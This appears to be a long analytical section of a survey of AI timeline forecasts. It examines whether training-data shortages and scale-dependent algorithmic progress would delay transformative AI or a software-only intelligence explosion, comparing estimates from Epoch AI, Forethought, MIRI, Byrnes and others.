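An early success on a benchmark can also mean that the task needed less effective compute than people thought. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, someone who predicted that growth perfectly but overestimated FrontierMath's requirement by a factor of 100 would have predicted success almost two years too late. That error needn't carry over to other tasks. The research mathematics of 2026 is better evidence than a benchmark for a lower requirement, because it is closer to the work AI would have to do to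 speed up its own development.

Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In Davidson's terms, either AI still can't do much of the work that people are paid for, so a large part of the gap remains, or it can and businesses have been slow to use it. The first explanation would make full automation later than the benchmark scores suggest. The second would delay AI's effect on the economy but wouldn't slow the AI companies much, because they can use their own models as soon as they have trained them.

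## The objection that training data will run short

Crox changed how fast the inputs to Davidson's model grow, while others thought the model left out an input. Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's report in late 2023. He accepted its central loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, but gave five independent reasons to expect later dates.

- Training data may get worse or stop growing.
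- Models built like those of 2020 lack common sense, and more compute won't give it to them.
- Automation will raise GDP by less than Davidson assumes, which leaves less money for chips and research.
- Extra research effort will achieve less than he assumes, because competing companies and countries duplicate each other's work.
- A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the supply of the best chips.

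Kannegieter puts numbers on only the last two. Davidson's model raises research effort to the power of 0.7, so doubling the effort yields about 1.6 times as much. Kannegieter thinks the power may be nearer 0.1, which would cut the yield to 1.07 times and move full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who tried the same change with faster settings got a delay of two or three years. Kannegieter estimates that losing Taiwan's factories would cause a delay of about 20 months. Forecasters on Metaculus at the time gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035, so the expected delay is about eight months.

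Davidson conceded that his assumptions about GDP were unrealistic, but thought that the share of GDP going into AI mattered more than the total. He suspected that much of the problem with common sense would shrink with scale, though he agreed that AI might need new algorithms, such as ones for memory, and that these could cause a significant delay. Kannegieter had cited ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 84% and the best program 31%. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a similar set a year later, so that evidence soon became outdated, but Kannegieter's argument about data has held up better.

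### What Kannegieter thought would run short

Nothing in Davidson's model depends on whether there is anything suitable to train on.

Kannegieter expected the web, the source of most training text, to deteriorate as AI-written pages crowded out human ones. Models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of the original material, a process researchers call model collapse. He compares it to photographing a photograph. If each copy keeps 90% of the detail in the one before, the seventh copy keeps less than half of the original detail.

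He also expected copyright lawsuits to stop AI companies from training on books, publishers to withdraw their articles, and powerful professions to block training on their work. Health care worried him most, because American doctors have an effective lobby and the sector makes up 18% of US GDP. So far the lawsuits have cost AI companies money but haven't made them give up their models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for books it had downloaded from pirate sites, but it didn't have to withdraw anything it had trained.

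Knowledge that nobody wrote down will stay scarce for longer. Experts rarely record how they reach a judgment, such as when a surgeon decides to stop operating, and in fields where mistakes are dangerous, an AI can't learn by making thousands of them. The world also keeps producing odd cases, like the truck full of traffic lights that confused a Tesla. A company with a hundred times more chips can train a larger model or go over the same text more often, but it still won't have a record of how experts make these judgments.

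Kannegieter says that problems like these could set Davidson's dates back by years or leave whole sectors out of AI's reach. He doesn't calculate the delay, and he couldn't have done so with Davidson's model, which has no setting for data.

### Generated data

Davidson agreed with the direction of this argument, but replied that AI-generated text might turn out to be better than random internet text. Kannegieter accepted that a breakthrough in such synthetic data would help a lot, but wanted to know how each example would stay realistic and how the whole collection would keep the right mix of cases. For example, a thousand invented medical records could each be plausible, yet together include far too few rare diseases.

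Developers can deal with the first worry wherever a computer can check the answer. An AI that attempts a thousand proofs and keeps the three that pass a proof checker has produced correct proofs that may not have been in its training data. The comparison to a photograph of a photograph, which can only lose detail, therefore fails for fields like mathematics and programming. It holds better where answers are hard or impossible to verify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), errors can compound from one generation of models to the next in such fields, including creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses.

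Checking does less to keep the data varied, because a proof checker can't detect which kinds of problem are missing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how generated text drifts towards the most common patterns and loses more variety each time a model learns from the previous model's output. This is more an objection to careless use of generated data than to the data itself. *RePro* (2025), which presents a way to rewrite web pages as new training text, treats synthetic data as a sound supplement and warns of model collapse only from indiscriminate use.

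### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), after adjusting for quality and repeated use. They expected language models to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if companies trained small models on unusually large amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the figure at only about 10 trillion tokens, probably because it counts just the high-quality text. It adds that models already train on nearly that much.

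By the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, the stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough to train a model with roughly 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run would need about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 1,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. At a fourfold increase each year, compute grows that much in about five years.

The stock of human text is far too small for the training run in Bio Anchors. By the same rule, training a network with 10^15 parameters, roughly the size Cotra assumed, takes about 10^32 FLOP, which matches her short-horizon anchor. It also takes 2 × 10^16 tokens, nearly 70 times the stock. A developer might be able to afford that run long before there was enough human text for it.

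However, better algorithms may make the available text go further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by Ho and colleagues, which found that most algorithmic progress comes from using data more efficiently. If so, the algorithms that make Cotra's run feasible would also reduce the text it needs.

High-quality text has become scarce about when forecasters said it would, but AI progress hasn't slowed down. Forethought, a research group where Davidson now works, offers an explanation in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It thinks the shortage did hold AI back in 2025, compared with a world that had more internet text, but that new techniques, especially reinforcement learning, made up for it.

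### Better data as a source of progress

If models depend heavily on their data, better data should make them more capable without a matching rise in training compute. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that this has already happened on a large scale. Forecasters usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement left after accounting for compute, so they count gains from better data as algorithmic progress too. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs much better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and contains a lot of generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also counts better data as part of software progress, and calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of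 a misnomer.

Millidge wrote from experience rather than measurements, but he proposed an experiment that would train old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, describes a small version of this. The experimenters combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Their yearly figures imply that making both changes was equivalent to only about 15 times the compute, far less than the 44 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

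These runs may exaggerate the importance of data, because small models have less capacity to spare for poor text than large ones do. The experimenters also think that better recipes mainly helped by making very large runs possible, an effect that small experiments can't measure. They didn't test generated data or reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress of the last two years.

A forecaster who accepts Millidge's claim shouldn't add it to the growth rate, because the threefold yearly progress in Epoch AI's measurements already includes better data. The claim matters for how long that rate will last. In the small experiment, data accounted for about two thirds of the yearly gains on a logarithmic scale. If the same is true of the threefold progress and the data gains stopped completely, algorithms would improve about 1.5-fold a year. With compute still growing fourfold, crossing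 five orders of magnitude, roughly the gap that Crox estimated in late 2024, would take six and a half years instead of four and a half. (This assumes that extra compute stays as useful when the data no longer improves, so the delay could be longer.)

For this reason, some people have taken the claim to imply longer timelines. The reader who posted Millidge's essay to a forum as *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* expected progress to slow when data runs out between 2028 and 2031. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure, because they think filtering web text gives a one-time boost but companies can keep producing data for the later stages of training, partly with AI's help. Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in web text came from testing different selections to see which worked best. Automated researchers could do that too, which might speed up data progress.

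Millidge moved slightly towards longer timelines because companies pay doctors and PhDs to write out their reasoning on many tasks, not because he expected data to run out. This reminds him of the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. He thinks an AI that still needs this much help lacks the ability to learn that AGI must have, and that covering every human skill this way would take very long and cost far too much.

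People don't need such coverage. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a survey of the dispute, gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. An AI method that was as sample-efficient, meaning it could learn as much from as little data, would end most of the shortage at once, since companies already have far more data than it would need. But like Byrnes's argument from the cortex, the example shows only that such a method is possible, not when anyone will find it.

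### What companies use instead

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The company needs a task and a way to score it, but not a written solution. This lets it turn compute into training data, which Kannegieter's argument treated as mostly impossible. The compute helps only where somebody can build the task and the scoring method.

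According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Some people guess that generating data also takes up about 20% of the companies' compute. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples, and start-ups turn existing software into practice environments where an AI has to rebuild it.

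This spending shows that good data is scarce enough to be worth a lot of money but can still be bought. Companies could spend several times more on outside data before it cost as much as their chips, but they may not get several times more data. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that human expertise is the main limit. To train models to resist attacks, he needs people who are very good at attacking them, and there are few to hire. He said that if you try to go much faster, "you'll just produce slop".

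AI's recent record fits this picture, since it has advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

### Data and self-accelerating progress

Many of the earliest forecasts rely on AI to speed up its own development, so a shortage of data would matter more if it broke that loop. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would go on accelerating with no growth in human researchers, chips or data. In their model the condition is

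a + b × c > 1

A 1% increase in existing algorithmic progress speeds up further progress by a%, a 1% increase in AI capability speeds it up by b%, and a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capability by c%. A shortage of training data would lower c, because a better algorithm would add less capability without suitable data to train on.

The economists put rough numbers on this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That works out to about 9% a point, which the economists think is probably too high. If a shortage of data halved the capability gained from better algorithms, the threshold would double to about 30%. On these figures, the feedback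 loop is still too weak to sustain itself even with enough data, though the economists think it is getting stronger.

They also describe a possible outcome in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms, which needs little outside data, but improves slowly at most other work for lack of examples. AI research would then accelerate without transforming the economy.

Forethought expects such a split to be brief. It separates three phases, and its answer is different for each.

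| Phase | Effect of limited data, in Forethought's view |
|---|---|
| AI catches up with humans at AI research | Possibly a significant delay |
| AI rapidly improves its own software | A slowdown, probably by less than a factor of two |
| AI learns most other jobs | In competitive industries, about a year |

Forethought expects the slowdown in the second phase for two reasons. Companies now improve their data using human experts and human-written software, but an AI better than those experts would have to create superior examples from scratch. New techniques would also lack the millions of tutorials, posts and programs that today's models learned older ones from. An AI could therefore match humans at using familiar methods but fall behind them again at using methods it had just invented.

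Forethought argues that neither problem would stop the acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. For example, three successive advances that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months if each took 50% longer, and each would still take half as long as the one before. But this assumes that the proportion stays about the same. If each new technique were further removed from anything humans had written about, the slowdown could grow with each advance and cancel the acceleration.

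By the third phase, Forethought expects AI to have found a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a human. Learning methods transfer between tasks better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's method learned both chess and Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to share these records, which often give them an edge over competitors. Forethought thinks they will either accept deals that keep the resulting AI for their own use or lose out to competitors that do.

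The argument therefore depends heavily on finding that method, and Forethought admits that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. It names other plausible approaches, such as letting a model learn during use instead of in training. But the year it allows for learning most jobs is only as reliable as the assumption that one of these approaches will work.

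Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that efficiency would be enough even for AI research. He told Transformer that much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and talked through their work, he would expect months of recording before anyone could begin, a failed first attempt, and more time to learn how to use the material. He thinks these delays would add several years to the process. Sceptics also argue that AI can't generate the missing data, because a model that doesn't understand a messy workplace can't produce realistic examples of one.

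Reed and Forethought disagree less than the title of Forethought's article suggests. Both think a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research, which is the phase that matters most for timelines. Such a delay would postpone an intelligence explosion even if a lack of data couldn't stop one. There is plenty of research code to train on, but little data that teaches good judgment about which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning on some tasks doesn't carry over to others, companies may have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job.

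### When a shortage would move the date

A shortage of training data would delay transformative AI only if the missing data were necessary, scarce and hard to replace, and remained so until after the compute was ready.

Ordinary web text is scarce, but companies have found enough substitutes to keep going. Models also need practice problems in mathematics and programming, but these are no longer scarce because AI can generate and check them. Records of how experts do other kinds of work come closest to meeting all the conditions for a delay. They are hard to collect and check, and an AI probably needs them to do nearly all cognitive work unless it learns much more efficiently than today's models. Automating AI research alone would require fewer of these records, so a forecaster who uses that threshold should expect a shorter delay.

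If each of the first three conditions has a 70% chance of holding, and they are independent, there is about a 34% chance that all three hold. A three-year delay in that case would add about one year to the average forecast.

The fourth condition depends on the forecast the critic starts from. Suppose companies need until 2033 to record enough experts at work. In the version of Davidson's model that Kannegieter examined, full automation arrives in 2040, so the shortage wouldn't change the date. In Crox's re-run, the compute is ready in late 2028, so the same shortage would cause a delay of more than four years.

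## Algorithmic gains that depend on the scale of training

Crox's faster growth rate relies on Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Other researchers have since published estimates from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. These estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because the researchers measured different things. There is also evidence that much of the measured progress happens only because companies keep using more compute. If so, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

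### What the rival figures measure

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and others published in 2024. The paper studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction over the period. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. A co-author, writing for Epoch AI, has since accepted that the paper's statistical model wrongly treated every company's methods as equally good at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this error, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

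Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked from test results instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Within each family, the models were built the same way and differed only in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

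The result is very sensitive to k, because if extra compute helps less, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The estimate is fourfold progress a year using only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only the Llama 3.1 models, and nobody knows why they differ. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year.

The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several levels on an index of benchmark scores, the author fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Over 2023 to 2025, a weighted average of the lines gives 60-fold progress a year and the median gives 16-fold. After considering other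 evidence, the author settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

A critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result, because their developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods and anyone who matched them later would look very efficient. When the author removed both models, the average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, and the critic conceded the point. The critic's other objection seems stronger. Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold progress a year, which suggests that the method can't support a precise figure. But the author predicted that the compute needed to match one particular model would fall 20-fold in the next year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. Both think that catching up is much faster than threefold a year.

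Matching an existing model's capabilities is easier than reaching them first, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT for 3% of the training compute. The first company to reach a capability has no existing model with that capability to distil. The catch-up rate is therefore a good guide to how soon a second company could train transformative AI, but it overstates how fast the compute requirement falls for the first.

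The Epoch AI author's own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This guess includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which are mostly missing from the public data. The table shows how long effective compute would take at each rate to grow by five orders of magnitude, roughly the gap Crox estimated, if physical compute grows fourfold a year.

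| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | Compute to predict text equally well | 3x | 4.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to do equally well on benchmarks, for the most capable models | 6x | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI | All training, as a personal guess | 10x | 3.1 |
| MIRI | Compute to match an existing model | 16x to 60x | 2.8 to 2.1 |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens a forecast by the full amount only if the remaining gap in effective compute is estimated from something other than past progress, such as the brain. A forecaster might instead think that AI needs two more improvements as large as some earlier one. If algorithms improved faster than people believed, that earlier improvement took more effective compute than they believed, and the next two will as well. The wider gap then cancels out the faster rate.

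### Where the gains came from

It is hard to list inventions that account for a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then swapped its modern components for older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The full set, together with the switch to transformers from the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so measuring inventions one at a time and combining the results this way exaggerates their joint effect.

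Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: about twofold for mixture-of-experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total came to 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They found a likely explanation by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend holds at larger scales, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute used in 2017, when it appeared, and has grown since. The changes that researchers have made to transformers since 2017 helped small and large models about equally.

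An algorithm is scale-dependent if its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Memory hardly matters in a small model but can limit developers working on a large one. Layer normalisation, by contrast, steadies the signals inside a network and helps at every size.

The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identified was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. The difference in results between the two approaches grows with scale, so the correction brought little benefit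 until training runs became large.

With 2023's compute, about 10^22 FLOP, the estimates combine as follows.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023's compute |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352x |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7x |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x |
| All together | About 3,360x |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000 and works out to a 2.1-fold gain a year. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law.

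The 352 is the least certain of these numbers. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Very few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings for the larger ones might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain.

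Other evidence suggests that they underestimated scale-dependence. They treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other, both growing with compute. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward it, though nobody has measured this well. Data filtering may help in small runs but become useless or harmful in very large ones.

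### Progress without a new algorithm

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show how gains that depend on scale affect the standard estimates. Suppose that transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs in the training runs of 2018, and 10N times as efficient in the much larger runs of 2025. Suppose also that everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute.

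As an illustration, suppose N is 60 and the largest training run grows from 10^20 FLOP in 2018 to 10^25 in 2025. An LSTM would need 6 × 10^21 FLOP to match the 2018 model and 6 × 10^27 to match the 2025 model. Measured this way, effective compute grows a million-fold, while physical compute grows 100,000-fold. The standard method would count the remaining factor of ten as algorithmic progress of about 1.4-fold a year for seven years, even though nobody discovered a better algorithm in that time.

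Someone who compares each new model with the transformer of 2018 would instead record no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues also find that measured progress depends on the baseline for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow compared with ordinary transformers. The result for transformers relies on the constant twofold gain that Forethought's evidence makes doubtful.

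Both ways of counting describe the same models correctly. They also give the same date if compute keeps growing at its past rate and the forecaster measures both the compute requirement and algorithmic progress against the same older algorithm. If compute growth speeds up or slows down, the dates differ because part of the "algorithmic" growth rate changes with it.

### Byrnes's audit

Setting scale-dependence aside, Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer and the right settings for it, amount to perhaps a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He credits mixture-of-experts with about threefold and five smaller techniques with less than 1.5-fold combined, and allows another twofold for anything he may have missed. He calls himself far from an expert, and had put the total at 3- to 5-fold before readers suggested things he had overlooked.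 Much of his audit relies on Gundlach and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their result.

The factor of ten doesn't include gains from data, which Byrnes counts separately. It also leaves out gains from reasoning and from the techniques that let models handle long documents, which he considers important but can't quantify.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown of that drop.

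| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Software tuned to the particular chips and setup | 2.5x |
| Better training data | 8x |

Excluding hardware gains, software and data made training 100 times cheaper, or 1.9-fold a year. Learning algorithms alone contributed only about 1.3-fold a year. Byrnes chose these factors to see whether his view could fit the total, rather than measuring them. Matching GPT-2 is also a very small task by today's standards, so the comparison can't reveal gains that appear only in large training runs.

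The audit conflicts with a guess from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He said in 2025 that algorithmic progress was perhaps fourfold a year. He has also said that the rate was only about 1.7-fold in 2020 and had probably risen a lot since. A fourfold gain every year for seven years would total a factor of 16,000, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. Amodei's guess doesn't imply that much, because he thinks progress was slower in earlier years, but Byrnes replies that even a generous reading implies at least 3,000.

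Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers the figure to 40%. If engineers bring it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But a forecaster who assumes all the new chips work at 60% has already counted that gain as compute, and would be including it again under algorithms. Such tuning is also limited, since no one can use more than 100% of a chip's theoretical speed. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it than he does.

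### If compute grows more slowly

Compute-based forecasts usually treat physical compute and algorithmic progress as separate trends. In Crox's central scenario, for example, both slow down, but he chose the size of each slowdown separately. If algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training, a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress, and the forecast date becomes later than it would from the compute slowdown alone.

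Forethought estimates the size of the effect from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, in which the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, so roughly half the progress disappears on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all of the remaining half comes from the one-time switch to transformers. In a period without an invention that important, progress at constant compute would be much slower.

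The table below shows how many years it takes to gain five orders of magnitude in effective compute under two assumptions. Algorithms improve threefold a year when compute grows fourfold a year, and some share of that improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the growth in compute.

| Yearly growth in compute | No gains depend on scale | Half do | Three quarters do |
|---|---|---|---|
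| 4x | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5x | 7.7 years | 10.3 years | 12.5 years |
| None | 10.5 years | 21 years | 42 years |

If algorithmic gains don't depend on the scale of training, as is usually assumed, slowing compute growth from fourfold to 1.5-fold delays the forecast date by three years. If half of those gains depend on scale, the delay is almost six years. In that case, compute growth faster than fourfold would also speed up algorithmic gains and bring the date forward further.

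A slowdown might also make new algorithms harder to find. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a method that works very well in large runs can look mediocre in small ones, or even worse than the method it should replace. Researchers who can't run large tests would overlook it.

For the same reason, a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold AI back for longer than the standard estimates imply. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters worried that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which would make any fixed cap obsolete, so they also wanted to restrict research on algorithms. If much of that threefold fall happens only when runs grow, the cap would work better by itself, with less need to restrict research.

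Recent progress is some evidence against the strongest version of this view. Epoch AI notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. Anthropic's December 2026 figures on its own training runs are also relevant. No one knows whether larger runs will unlock better algorithms than past runs did. Forethought points out that if each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worthwhile, progress at earlier levels is a weak guide to progress at the next, and progress at constant compute could be faster than before.

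### If the higher figures are right

With rapid algorithmic progress, a training run that nobody could afford today may soon become ordinary. Suppose transformative AI would take 10^30 FLOP with present methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after five years it would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 200 times the compute used for GPT-4. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would take 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 used. In that case a slowdown in chips would make little difference, and many companies could afford the run.

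The second result assumes that tenfold progress would continue if the scale of training stayed the same. The evidence for that is weak, because none of the published estimates separates the effect of new algorithms from the growing advantage of old ones. Ho and colleagues say they assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test that assumption.

A scale-dependent algorithm may also save more compute than present measurements show, because its advantage grows with scale and the run that produces transformative AI may be much larger than today's. In Byrnes's example, a method's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold for every five orders of magnitude of compute, so its advantage at 10^30 FLOP would be 100 times its advantage at 10^20 FLOP. But a forecaster who uses the standard rate of algorithmic progress has already included this effect, since that rate counts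 the growing advantage as yearly progress.

Scale-dependence makes timelines depend more on how fast compute grows, but doesn't by itself make them longer or shorter. A forecaster who expects training runs to keep growing fourfold a year can keep using the measured rates of algorithmic progress, but one who expects rising costs to slow that growth around 2030 should expect a longer wait after that year than the usual calculation gives.

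### The ratio r

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software faster and faster while compute stays roughly fixed. Such an explosion might not happen if algorithms need growing compute to keep improving.

Most models of it turn on a ratio called r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

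r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1, doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. In the simplest version of the model, doubling efficiency also lets the same chips do research twice as fast. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. With an r of 2, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long. With an r of 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research and so twice as long.

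Scale-dependent algorithms inflate the numerator. To explain how, Davidson uses numbers that he made up for the purpose. Suppose that mixture-of-experts makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP 4 times as efficient. Researchers discover it in 2020, when runs use 10^22 FLOP, and later measure its benefit at 10^25. They record a fourfold gain, but most of it came from the thousandfold growth in compute. In an intelligence explosion the compute would hardly grow, so the same discovery would bring a gain nearer to 1.1-fold. (At 10^22 FLOP it would presumably be a little more than that.)

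Davidson accepts that this makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably don't wait for a thousandfold increase before they measure their gains. He guesses that they compare each new model with the previous year's methods. In his example, which again uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. The company divides 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 and reports a gain of about threefold.

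To remove the bias, the company would also train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. The bias is much smaller than in the first example because compute only tripled between the two measurements.

His reasoning about frequent measurement is sound, but he can't show with invented numbers that the remaining bias is small enough to ignore. Because r depends on the growth rate, the gains have to be compared using logarithms. Reducing the gain from 3.3-fold, before rounding, to 2.5-fold lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2, just above the threshold, would fall to about 0.9, just below it.

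The experiments with LSTMs give a rough idea of how large the bias could be. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. At that rate, tripling the compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.6, compared with 1.3 in Davidson's example. This is close to a worst case, because one year's algorithms rarely differ from the last year's as much as transformers differ from LSTMs. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the comparison at constant compute, which would give a better estimate of the bias than any of these guesses.

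Even a modest correction matters because the best estimates of r are so close to the threshold. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli models an intelligence explosion that requires AI both to become able to do more research tasks and to do them with less compute. He finds that the first is probably happening fast enough and that the second is close to the minimum rate required. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress contributes 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

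The newer, higher measurements instead raise estimates of r. Many of those estimates used the threefold rate from 2024, and replacing it with tenfold would roughly double them if research inputs grew as fast as people assumed. The Epoch AI author considered both corrections and came to think an explosion less likely than before, though still possible. Which correction is larger depends on how much of the tenfold rate would remain if compute were held constant, and nobody outside the companies has the data to determine that.

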